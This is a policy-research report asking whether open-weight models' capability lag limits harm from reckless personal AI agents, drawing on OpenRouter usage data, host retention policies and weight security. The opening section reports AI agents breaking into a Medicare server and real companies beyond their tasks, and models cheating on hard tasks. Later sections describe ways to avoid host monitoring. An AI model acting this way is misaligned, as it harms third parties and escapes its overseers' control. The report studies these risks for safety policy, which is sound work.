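The best-documented incident took place in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. In the early hours of 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent, running without the safeguards usual in public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other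 files and created a small test file.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the message a day and a half later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

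The known damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the same about personal information in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He still called the breach unacceptable and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

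The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Meta model, told to attack a fictitious company in a test, also broke into a real one whose website used the same name. A contractor had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic traced three break-ins by its own models to the same contractor's mistake. OpenAI's staff learned of their models' intrusion into Hugging Face only after Hugging Face disclosed it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* puts much of the blame on small operational errors like these and on tasks so hard that models turned to cheating.

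These were mostly internal runs with weakened safeguards, so they do not show that the controls on paying customers failed. For example, all six cases OpenAI published on 16 September came from training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. But models also misbehave outside tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its models, and METR believes most of the 24 occurred during real use.

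The Medicare case matters for the buffer argument because the agent broke into a government server while doing a dull research task, without malicious instructions. A careless customer could set a similar task, and the provider's filters would then be the main safeguard. OpenAI also took weeks to notice what its own agent had done, despite having complete records. Forlini reports that the company has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all such runs. These changes should shorten the delay inside the company, but customers' agents need the internet to do their work, and many of their accidents will be less conspicuous than an attack on a server.

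Outsiders also depend on the companies to report such failures. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune in September that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events.

### How much of the premise survives

If the operator in the matplotlib case had used only closed models, no identity check would have singled out a hobbyist interested in scientific software. The strongest filters do not cover rude blog posts about volunteers, and the agent probably did too little work to reach a rate limit. OpenAI's monitor might have paused the agent, but only if the agent was using an OpenAI model at the time and publishing the post looked like a departure from instructions that encouraged independence. To complain, Shambaugh would first have had to find out which company to contact.

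So the first premise holds for some acts but not for delegation. Closed providers make it much harder for an agent to carry out a cyberattack or other work that their filters target, even when its owner is foolish rather than malicious. They can also shut off an entire model in an emergency. But they do not stop owners from giving a frontier agent wide access to their own accounts and leaving it unsupervised, and outside a few sensitive areas they do not forbid it.

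This weakens the buffer argument, which relies on reckless users moving to less capable open-weight models. People who want an agent to attack networks or write malware have a strong reason to switch, but those who want one to handle email, money and errands without asking permission will rarely meet a safety control that makes switching worthwhile. If they stay with the best closed model, the capability lag offers no protection, though the filters and the off switch still offer some.

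## Which models do personal and hobbyist agents run on?

Many OpenClaw users reach their models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models with one account. There they mostly use cheap models from Chinese companies, and most of those models probably have published weights. That gives some support to the buffer argument's premise that the least cautious users rely on open-weight models. But OpenRouter's data cover only part of OpenClaw's use and count tokens, not people.

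### Owners and their choices

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw came out in November 2025 and had more than 370,000 GitHub stars, a kind of public bookmark, by August 2026. OpenClaw can run commands, manage files, browse the web and send emails. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, does much the same. It differs mainly in how it remembers past work and in writing reusable instructions for itself, according to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*.

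The blogger uzyn argues in *Who is OpenClaw for?* that people who can follow OpenClaw's installation steps often cannot judge the security risks of what they have installed. Ma and colleagues studied Reddit posts by OpenClaw users and found that owners who liked what their agent could do on its own tended to give it more access. One owner was arranging a phone number and a debit card for their agent.

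Owners choose a model by naming it in OpenClaw's settings, and the setup program suggests one. According to ClawDocs' *Model Selection Guide*, an unofficial guide with prices from October 2026, a new setup with an Anthropic account defaults to Claude Opus 5.5. If the owner configures no model, OpenClaw uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Owners who sign up through OpenRouter get an automatic setting that lets OpenRouter choose a model for each request, so some of the tokens OpenRouter counts come from models that it chose, not the owner.

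OpenClaw's *FAQ* recommends the strongest recent model available, especially for agents that use tools or read untrusted text, because attackers can hijack weaker models more easily. An owner who accepted the usual defaults and followed this advice would probably end up using a closed model.

### OpenRouter's figures

Around 4 December 2026, OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* page put OpenClaw's use at 10.5 trillion tokens across 504 models. OpenRouter says in *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* that its rankings cover the previous 30 days. The ten most-used models accounted for 81% of the tokens.

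| Model | Developer | Tokens (billions) | Share | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 Preview | StepFun | 3,030 | 28.9% | Unclear |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 1,540 | 14.7% | Probably published |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | 1,410 | 13.4% | Probably published |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 965 | 9.2% | Probably published |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 523 | 5.0% | Probably published |
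| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 347 | 3.3% | Published |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | DeepSeek | 216 | 2.1% | Published |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0423 | DeepSeek | 187 | 1.8% | Published |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 164 | 1.6% | Published |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 125 | 1.2% | Closed |

Only some cheap Chinese models have open weights. GLM 5.3, whose cyber skills Epoch measured, is one of them. Best AI Roundup's *StepFun* page lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra as an open model. OpenClaw offers a way to run DeepSeek V4 locally, which requires the weights.

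The evidence for the four entries marked "probably published" is how their developers released closely related models. For instance, SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3* page describes M3 as an open-weight flagship with a repository on Hugging Face, but does not cover M3.1 Flash. Step 5 Preview is harder to classify because it is not a Flash model. According to LLM Reference's *Step Models by StepFun*, the company publishes the weights of its Flash models and keeps others proprietary.

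Models with published weights therefore account for only 9% of OpenClaw's tokens on OpenRouter. Models whose weights are probably published add 42%, which brings the open-weight share to about half. If StepFun has published Step 5 Preview's weights too, the share is at least 80%. The other 494 models, some open-weight and some closed, make up 19%.

Hermes Agent uses about five times as many tokens on OpenRouter as OpenClaw does. A copy of OpenRouter's *Hermes Agent* page lists a monthly total of 54.4 trillion tokens, with the two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounting for 39%. GPT-6 Luna ranked ninth. Owners of the two agents seem to prefer similar models, except that Step 5 Preview had only 3% of Hermes Agent's tokens.

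Step 5 Preview's lead among OpenClaw users may be temporary. In another copy of OpenRouter's OpenClaw ranking, probably from slightly earlier, the model had 46% of 13.6 trillion tokens. Its use then fell by more than 3 trillion tokens, while the combined use of all other models barely changed. A free or discounted offer could explain this drop better than a change in what users want. NVIDIA offered Step 5 Preview free on its own service, where developers called it 22 million times in 30 days, but this does not show what OpenRouter's customers paid.

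### What the figures miss

OpenRouter's figures cover only requests that pass through its service from apps that opt into its tracking. An OpenClaw owner can also pay a model's developer directly or sign in with a ChatGPT subscription. A Claude subscription can work too, despite Anthropic's restrictions on such agents, if OpenClaw sends its requests through Anthropic's Claude Code program. Nous Research's *LLM and Model Providers* lists similar options for Hermes Agent.

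These direct routes probably hide more use of closed models than of open-weight ones. Somebody who only wants Claude gains little from OpenRouter, which is most useful to people who compare prices and switch often. Open-weight models generated 69% of the tokens on OpenRouter that the investor Tunguz could classify as open or closed. Tunguz cautions that OpenRouter "is not the whole AI economy" and that open models still handle only a fraction of all AI use.

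OpenRouter's data leaves out open-weight models that people run on their own computers, because those models send nothing to OpenRouter. Nous Research also collects no usage data from Hermes Agent. The available evidence shows only which models self-hosters like. In *local coding models*, Tunguz counted the models named in a Hacker News discussion about replacing Claude or GPT with a local model for everyday programming. The 35-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 had 33% of the mentions, and the 27-billion-weight version had 20%. The count does not measure how many people run personal agents on local models.

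Token counts are also a poor guide to which model makes the important decisions. OpenClaw checks every 30 minutes by default whether anything needs doing, and ClawDocs recommends a cheap model for these checks. Suppose an agent uses 20,000 tokens for each of its 48 daily checks on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and 40,000 tokens for each of the five tasks its owner gives it daily on Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek then accounts for 83% of the tokens, although Claude does all the work that could cause serious harm.

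Ranking the models by spending would give a different order again. CodeSOTA's *Hermes Agent* page estimates costs from OpenRouter's April 2026 figures, assuming that 72% of tokens are input. Claude Opus 4.6 had about 5% of the tokens in that sample, but at CodeSOTA's average price they would have cost about $1.1 million in a month. With the same share of input tokens at October's list prices, a million tokens cost $8.48 on Claude Opus 5.5 and about 55 cents on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its peak rate.

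Votes come closer to counting people, though they only count those who choose to vote. On 3 May 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 ranked first in the user votes on Price Per Token's *Best AI Models for OpenClaw* (2026), followed by GLM 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6.

### From Claude to cheaper models

Claude was the natural first choice when OpenClaw became popular. An early copy of OpenClaw's *Model Provider Quickstart* used Claude Opus 4.5 in its example settings. In early 2026, Chazin, in *saving money with openclaw models*, described spending about $20 a day with Anthropic before looking for alternatives. Chazin also reported that OpenClaw's creator still recommended Claude Opus 4.6 over all other models, partly because it was good at resisting hijacking.

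Open-weight models were already popular on OpenRouter by then. Accio's company blog post *OpenClaw platform drives AI model usage to record highs* cites Chinese media reports that Kimi K2.5 led the rankings in early February, though its sources disagreed about the model's exact position. The people who followed the official example and those who used OpenRouter may have been largely different groups from the start.

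Anthropic's limits on subscriptions gave owners another reason to switch. On 27 March, Hugging Face published *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), a guide for owners who had lost access on how to move their agents to open models, usually "at a fraction of the cost". Hugging Face hosts such models, so it had an interest in the move. By May, Z.ai's GLM 5 Turbo was first in a copy of OpenRouter's ranking, with 885 billion tokens. No closed model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google placed above tenth in the December ranking.

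OpenRouter's other customers made the same shift. Models from Chinese open-source labs rose from about 2% of all its traffic in mid-2025 to more than half in 2026, according to Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, written for the research firm Sacra. Asplund attributes this to developers replacing expensive frontier models with cheaper ones for easier tasks. People running personal agents seem to have switched as part of a wider effort to cut costs.

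### Money or freedom?

The buffer argument expects reckless owners to move to open-weight models because closed providers restrict them. The available evidence points mostly to cost.

Ma and colleagues used a language model to classify 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about OpenClaw, written between 31 January and 26 April 2026, by the main value at stake in each. About 23% concerned the money and resources an agent used, and about 10% concerned security, privacy and what the agent could access. One owner was annoyed to be paying for Claude Sonnet to check 48 times a day whether anything was scheduled. Another had found that a $40 GitHub subscription gave more use of Claude than a more expensive plan from Anthropic. That owner wanted a cheaper way to keep using the same closed model.

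The study was not designed to detect owners who want to escape a provider's safety rules. None of its 21 values covers that motive specifically, and its autonomy category mostly captures what owners want their agents to do. It also counts posts, not owners, so someone who posts often can be counted many times.

All ten models in the December ranking are standard releases from their developers. Someone who mainly wanted an agent that never refuses would have reason to choose a model with its safeguards removed, and OpenClaw's *Model provider quickstart* lists a provider called Abliteration, which is also the name of a technique for removing refusals. The ranking therefore suggests that a wish to avoid refusals is not the main reason for most of the use on OpenRouter, though altered models on private computers would not appear there.

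Price does not fully explain which models owners choose, because the cheapest closed models now compete with open-weight ones on price. For short prompts, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs $0.30 and $1.20 at peak times, and half that otherwise. Owners who looked only at these prices would choose Luna or Haiku.

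But agents often send long prompts because they reread earlier messages and tool results at each step. One owner in Ma and colleagues' study complained of using more than 100,000 tokens just to send the word "test". Above that length, Haiku's prices rise fivefold, which makes it more expensive than DeepSeek. Owners may also get better work for the money from DeepSeek, or they may use a free model on OpenRouter.

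Some owners do want more control. Hugging Face recommends running a model at home to those who want privacy and "full control", and sudden changes to a provider's terms give people a practical reason to want both. But someone who wants an agent to keep working when Anthropic changes its subscription rules doesn't necessarily want one that will help with a cyberattack.

### How far behind personal agents are

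The models that personal agents use most are generally not the ones that set the headline lag of about three months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was available for almost the whole period covered by the December ranking but did not make the top ten, so it had at most 1.2% of OpenClaw's tokens. GLM 5.3 was used less than a third as much as its Flash version.

Flash models are usually smaller and faster versions of a company's main model. Qwen 3.5 Flash was roughly ten months behind the frontier when it came out. If DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiniMax M3.1 Flash are similarly far behind the frontier, many personal agents run on models that trail it by well over three months.

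Cheap models can still be large. Step 5 Preview has about 600 billion weights but uses only 27 billion of them for each token, which keeps its running cost down. OpenRouter describes its successor, Step 5, as StepFun's flagship for agentic work. The most-used model in the OpenClaw ranking may therefore be closer to the frontier than the Flash models below it.

Agents on home computers are probably further behind. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends running OpenClaw with the 27-billion-weight Qwen 3.6 on graphics cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. For cards with 12 to 16 gigabytes, it recommends models with 9 or 12 billion weights. ClawDocs warns that models with fewer than about 14 billion weights often fail at tasks that require several tool calls.

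Much of this extra lag comes from owners saving money rather than from their using open weights. An owner who chooses GPT-6 Luna also gives up the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI still controls the model. Price limits an agent's capability only until its owner decides that a task is worth paying more for. In OpenClaw, an owner can switch to a stronger model with one short chat command.

### The least cautious owners

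No public data show whether the least cautious owners choose different models from everyone else. OpenRouter does not report how much access an agent has or whether anyone approves its actions. Ma and colleagues recorded what owners worried about but did not compare how cautious the users of different models were.

Many careless setups exist. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify agents, cites reports from late March 2026 that about 500,000 OpenClaw installations were reachable from the open internet and that attackers could directly exploit more than 15,000 of them through known flaws. OpenClaw's developers intended its control program to accept connections only from the owner's computer, but some owners exposed it by mistake and others deliberately. The counts do not show which models these installations used, and someone can make the same mistake with Claude Opus 5.5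 as with DeepSeek.

Some careless owners will accept the setup program's suggestion, which is often a closed model, while others will switch to an open-weight model to save money. Owners who ignore the advice to use strong models would also end up with weaker ones, which would fit the buffer argument.

Using an open-weight model can be a precaution. One owner in Ma and colleagues' study planned to use local models only for internal material. Researchers could test whether reckless owners are more likely to use open-weight models by asking owners which model handles their agent's riskiest tasks, what the agent can access and which actions need approval.

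## Can the companies that host open-weight models control their use?

The best open-weight models are too large for almost anyone to run at home, so most people who want to use one depend on a company that hosts it. A host could refuse requests or close accounts, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. But several hosts keep no record of what their customers send, and a customer turned away by one host can usually find the same model at another.

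### The memory a large model needs

A model has to sit in fast memory while it runs. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has about 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits, or half a byte, each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes. The files total 1.56 terabytes, according to a guide by the chipmaker AMD (2026). They are larger because they also contain the scaling factors needed to read the compressed numbers, and because Moonshot stores some parts of the model at higher precision.

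Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model uses 104 billion weights for each token, a small fraction of the total. This saves computation but not memory. Most of the weights belong to blocks called experts, and the model picks 16 out of 896 for each token. The next token may need different ones, so all of them have to stay in memory.

AMD ran Kimi K3 on a single server with eight of its MI355X chips. The weights filled about 205 of the about 309 gigabytes of memory on each chip. Northflank, which helps customers deploy such models, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for commercial service, but the owner of one agent doesn't need to serve thousands of customers.

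Even one server is expensive. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 page on Hugging Face, users' estimates of the cost ranged from about $100,000 for 16 linked Nvidia desktop machines to $1.5 million for a dedicated cluster. The user who proposed the desktop machines had not yet tried Kimi K3 on them.

The 27-billion-weight Qwen 3.6 is about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, so it fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card with some room left for the text the agent is working on.

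A host can spread the cost of a server over many customers. An agent that makes 48 small checks and carries out five tasks a day, using about 1.2 million tokens, would cost roughly 50 cents a day at the price AISI calculated for GLM-5.2. At that rate, $100,000 would pay for some 500 years of use, or about 50 years of Kimi K3 if it cost ten times as much. Someone who buys the hardware anyway must strongly want privacy or independence, or have far more work for it than one agent can supply.

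### What each company sees

Suppose an OpenClaw agent uses Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, and its owner tells it to deal with their unpaid invoices. The harness, which runs on the owner's computer, sends OpenRouter a request containing the owner's instructions, a list of the tools the agent can use, the conversation so far and the text of any emails the agent has opened. OpenRouter picks a host that offers Kimi K3 and forwards the request. The host runs the model and returns the next step, such as a command to pay a supplier. The harness carries out the command and sends the result back with the next request.

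OpenRouter handles the text and has the owner's account and payment details. The host handles the same text, but its customer is OpenRouter, so it may not know who the owner is. Some owners link their own host account to OpenRouter, in which case the host knows them too. Either company could refuse to process the request.

The companies would learn a good deal from the list of tools alone. If it includes a payment tool and the agent is instructed never to ask for approval, a filter could recognise a risky arrangement before the agent spends anything. But neither company can see whether the owner is watching the screen, or whether the harness will ask for confirmation before a payment. They also can't see how much money is in the account unless the agent looks it up.

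A host can learn much about a task from one request, because the request contains the conversation so far. But the host learns little about the agent's other tasks, and OpenRouter may send later requests to a different host. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. Its examples include people who spread an attack over several accounts and agents that keep acting after their users have told them to stop.

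### What the companies keep

Together AI's *Zero data retention* describes a common arrangement among hosts. By default, Together does not store new customers' prompts or the models' answers. It does keep each request's token count, model name and time, along with account and billing details. Fireworks AI makes a similar promise for open models in *Data handling*, and FriendliAI does so across its services in *Zero data retention*.

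Mistral, a French developer that also serves its own models, has a stricter policy. According to its *Zero data retention*, it asks customers for a legitimate reason before agreeing not to store their data, and it may refuse.

Google Cloud screens requests with automated classifiers. If these raise suspicion, Google may store the customer's prompts for up to 90 days and have employees read them. Staff may then contact the customer, and Google may suspend or close the account if the problem continues or is severe. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default. OpenRouter indicates that Google also retains data for safety purposes when customers use open-weight models on Vertex, its model-hosting service.

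| Company | Role | Prompts and answers stored by default | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Router | None | Customer opts in; suspected child abuse material; some endpoints that keep data to prevent abuse |
| Together AI | Host | None for new customers | Customer opts in; uploaded files |
| Fireworks AI | Host | None for open models | Batch jobs; one interface that stores conversations for up to 30 days |
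| FriendliAI | Host | None | Customer opts in on a dedicated server |
| Mistral | Developer and host | Stored | Mistral approves a request to store nothing |
| Google Cloud | Large cloud | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement |

The records Together keeps could show that an agent runs day and night, but not whether it is sorting photographs or moving money. They would also be of little use after an accident. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing records of past agent runs. A host that had deleted the text of those runs could not have done this.

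Google monitors some closed models much more closely. For Claude Fable, GPT Astra and even the cheap GPT Luna, Google Cloud normally keeps every prompt and answer for up to 30 days, and both Google and the model's developer search these logs for abuse. Anthropic also requires customers who use Fable 5 through Google to share this data with it. The developer of a closed model can insist on such monitoring because a cloud company needs the developer's consent to offer the model. The developer of an open-weight model has far less leverage over a host that has already downloaded the weights.

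### Checking requests without storing them

A company that promises not to store requests can still do some monitoring. OpenRouter announced that from 27 October 2026 it would screen all requests in transit for child sexual abuse material, including those from customers who had chosen zero retention. It may keep flagged material for human review and legally required reports.

A host could use the same approach to look for attempts to erase or break into a server. It would be harder to judge whether an ordinary action was careless. The owner may want a thousand files deleted, and a filter that sees only one request may lack the context to tell.

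OpenAI is testing a system called Private Safety Processing, which is meant to detect misuse without staff reading customers' conversations. The conversations stay on servers the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys the customer holds. Automated checks look for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any problem they find. If this works, a company hosting open-weight models could adopt something similar, but it would have to pay for the system and accept that some customers would leave for a host without one.

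### Rules and enforcement

OpenRouter's *Terms of Service*, last updated in August 2026, require users to be at least 18 and ban false identities and multiple accounts. Users may have to give an email address or other contact details to register. They can buy as little as $5 of credit, by card through Stripe or with cryptocurrency through Coinbase. A careless owner has little reason to give a false email address, so OpenRouter could at least send them a warning.

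OpenRouter's terms allow it to block any input it finds objectionable, remove a model or close an account without notice. It may also cut off a user at a host's request, which gives a host some influence over people it cannot identify. OpenRouter screens for child abuse material and known malware, and warns that it and the model providers monitor use and will flag unauthorised attempts to defeat a model's safeguards.

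OpenRouter's list of prohibited conduct covers crime, fraud, malware and interference with networks, but not how much freedom an agent may have. It makes users solely responsible for "implementing appropriate human review and safeguards". An owner who gives an agent a bank card and leaves the agent unsupervised for a month therefore breaks no obvious rule, and the same is true with most closed providers.

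Public examples of inference hosts closing the accounts of careless agent owners are hard to find. The clearest evidence on enforcement concerns sexual images, which are easier to define than recklessness and already break most companies' rules. Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face about an investigation by the watchdog AI Forensics in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. The watchdog had looked at Spaces, web pages on Hugging Face where visitors can run models set up by other users.

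AI Forensics reviewed nearly 500 Spaces and found signs that 3% of them moderated their output. None moderated the prompts or images that visitors submitted. Seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces undressed a clothed woman in an image when given a six-word prompt. AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces without advertising them for sexual content, and 73% of the requests those Spaces received were sexual.

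Hugging Face reportedly told WIRED that it was not technically able to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. OpenRouter's plan to screen all its traffic for one kind of material shows that a company can screen requests when they all pass through its own system in a similar form. Hugging Face Spaces are more varied because their creators write the software that handles each request. The audit provides little direct evidence about agents on services like Together or Fireworks, but it shows that enforcement can fall far short of a written ban.

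### Removing a model from download sites

Download sites can make an open-weight model harder to find or download. When the Hugging Face community flags a model as high-risk, the company considers showing it less prominently, asking its owner to make it private, requiring permission to download it, or disabling access. These measures could affect a hobbyist who picks models from a list of popular ones, but not people who already have a copy.

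After pressure from payment processors, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that depicted real people. It gave uploaders a short period of notice before removing the files. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users used that time to organise on the chat service Discord, download the models and upload them to Hugging Face.

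Image models of this kind are often small add-ons that volunteers can easily store. A 1.56-terabyte model is harder to store, but any company that serves it needs a copy and could share it again. Removing such a model would slow its spread among casual users more if the main inference hosts also dropped it, because few of those users could run it themselves.

Regulators can change what the sites require of their users. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, calls sites like Hugging Face gatekeepers for powerful models and compares the sites to app stores. Hugging Face changed its terms of service after eSafety raised concerns about compliance. The AI Forensics findings show that new terms help only if someone enforces them.

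### Ways around a strict host

Any company with enough servers can offer an open-weight model, subject to a licence that may be difficult to enforce. If one host refuses a customer, it loses the income, but the customer may still be able to run its agent through another host.

Routers make switching between hosts even easier. OpenRouter lists hosts' data storage policies and lets users avoid hosts whose policies they dislike. An owner who insists on zero retention can also exclude hosts that keep prompts to prevent abuse. Most people who use this setting probably want to protect their own or their customers' secrets, but the setting also sends business away from the hosts that monitor most, even if nobody is trying to escape supervision.

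Some hosts operate abroad, including Moonshot, which sells access to its own Kimi models. An American rule could require OpenRouter to stop sending requests to hosts that don't comply, but an owner could still open an account directly with a foreign host. That takes more effort than changing a setting, and some careless owners would not bother. Others already buy from Chinese developers because their prices are low.

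An owner can also rent a server and install the model on it. The cloud company knows who pays the bill and how heavily the chips are used, but it normally has no reason to look at the prompts, which go straight from the agent to the rented machine. Northflank offers to help teams run Kimi K3 on rented machines or their own hardware. The cloud company could shut down the server if a victim or the police traced an attack to it, but until then it would be unlikely to notice an agent that was merely careless.

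### Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing

Banks have to verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions, a set of duties called "know your customer". Policymakers have proposed similar identity checks for companies that rent out computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have made American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

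The draft's identity checks came from a January 2021 presidential order, and its reports on training came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues note, but the identity checks still had their basis in the 2021 order. The draft had not become a binding rule by the end of 2025.

Even if the rule had been in force, it would have done little about careless agents. Its reporting duty applied to training a model, and an agent's owner only runs one. The rule covered services on which customers can install software they choose. That clearly includes rented servers, but arguably not a host that sells access to a fixed list of models. The rule was also aimed at foreigners, so an American hobbyist would have had to do little more than show that they were American.

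Identity checks would still help in some cases. A host that knew its customers could stop a banned owner from coming back under another email address and warn an owner whose agent was causing trouble. It could also carry out an order aimed at particular people, which Anthropic could not do when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5.

Identity checks also have a drawback, because researchers, journalists and people who live under repressive governments may have good reasons not to link their names to their requests. And if a host never examines traffic, the checks only help it identify who was responsible after an accident. Banking rules require both identity checks and monitoring, but the Commerce Department's draft included no general duty to monitor how people used the models they ran.

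### Whom a host could restrain

Routers and hosts can most easily restrain an owner who came to OpenRouter for low prices, pays by card and never changes the privacy settings. Either could block this owner's agent when it tries to attack a server, limit its spending, or pause it and warn the owner. The companies already have the technical means to do much of this, but little commercial reason to. If a model proved dangerous, the main hosts could also withdraw it together, and most of these agents would lose access to it the same day.

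An owner who cares strongly about privacy or independence is harder for hosts to control. Strict rules at a few hosts would push them towards a more permissive host, or towards a rented server if they have the money and skill. Rules would make much difference only if they covered nearly all hosts and cloud companies, and a cloud company would still see far less of what the agent was doing than an inference host would.

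No host can restrain someone who runs a model on their own hardware. Most people can only run models small enough for a home graphics card, and such models trail the frontier by ten months to a year. The few who can spend $100,000 or more could privately run the largest open-weight models, which lag by a few months.

Most agents that run on the largest open-weight models depend on hosting companies that could supervise them but mostly choose not to. The buffer argument assumes that no company can control open-weight models, which is true mainly for small models and for people who can pay for powerful hardware.

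## Could leaks, theft or copying remove the gap?

A thief who published the weights of a leading closed model could remove the gap in a day, but the attackers most able to steal the weights have the least reason to publish them. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is far more common. The best open-weight models lag by about three months, and that figure already includes any help their developers got from distillation.

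### Two leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced a family of models called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and hobbyists soon had the smaller models running on laptops. The leak did little to close the gap with the frontier. LLaMA was roughly as good as GPT-3, which was almost three years old, and OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after the link appeared. But it helped create a community of people who ran and altered models at home, and in July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

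The second leak came closer to the frontier. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and it scored near GPT-4 on some tests. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. Mistral did not force Hugging Face to remove the copy. It was one of the strongest models hobbyists could download until Meta published Llama 3 a few months later.

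Both developers had given their weights to outsiders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not normally do this with their best models, although Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which means more data centres and staff have to be secured. A leak of a leading model today would probably require a disloyal employee or a serious mistake at one of these companies.

### How hard the weights are to steal

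The usual framework for judging a developer's defences comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. The report sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines five matching security levels. A developer at a given level can probably stop attackers of the matching class. A summary of the same title by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes 38 distinct lines of attack.

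| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading states | A hundred specialists, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by leading states | A thousand specialists, several years, $1 billion |

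Developers reveal little about where they stand on this scale. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that laboratories sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, but expects this to become less common. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a proposed standard for the top level, is only in its first version.

Anthropic gave one of the clearer public accounts of its security in May 2025, when it tightened protections for Claude Opus 4. The protections were meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, which corresponds roughly to level 3, but explicitly excluded the most capable states and sophisticated insiders. One measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which gives defenders more time to notice a transfer. Copying 1.56 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3, would take about 35 hours at 100 megabits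 per second and 144 days at 1 megabit per second.

No theft of a leading closed model's weights is publicly known, but this is only modest reassurance because a competent spy would try to leave no trace. People have stolen other AI secrets. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers, which he had copied into a note-taking app and uploaded to a personal account.

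Know-how of this kind is harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal it and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. But a rival who obtains the know-how still has to train a model, and careless users benefit only if the rival publishes that model.

### Would a thief publish the weights?

A state that stole a model would probably keep it secret, because publishing it would give the model to its rivals, alert the victim and put the spies' access at risk. The state might use the model for military or intelligence work, which could be very dangerous, but hobbyists' agents would be no more capable than before.

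Criminals would have more reason to publish. Extortion gangs already copy companies' files, threaten to release them unless the victim pays, and sometimes carry out the threat. An insider who believes everyone should have powerful AI might publish without asking for money. The leaks of 2023 and 2024 both seem closest to this case. But criminals and insiders usually have far fewer resources than a state, so a developer at level 3 has a fair chance of stopping them.

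A rival company with a stolen model could run it privately, train its own model on the outputs and release that as an ordinary open-weight model. The public would get much of the stolen model's ability some months later, and outsiders would find it hard to tell where that ability came from.

Even if stolen weights were published, not every careless user could run the model right away. Few people could run a model of that size at home, and established hosts would hesitate to sell access to it, though a small host in a country where the victim could not easily sue might do so. Outsiders might also lack the software to run an unfamiliar design, which was not a problem when LLaMA leaked because Meta had published its code.

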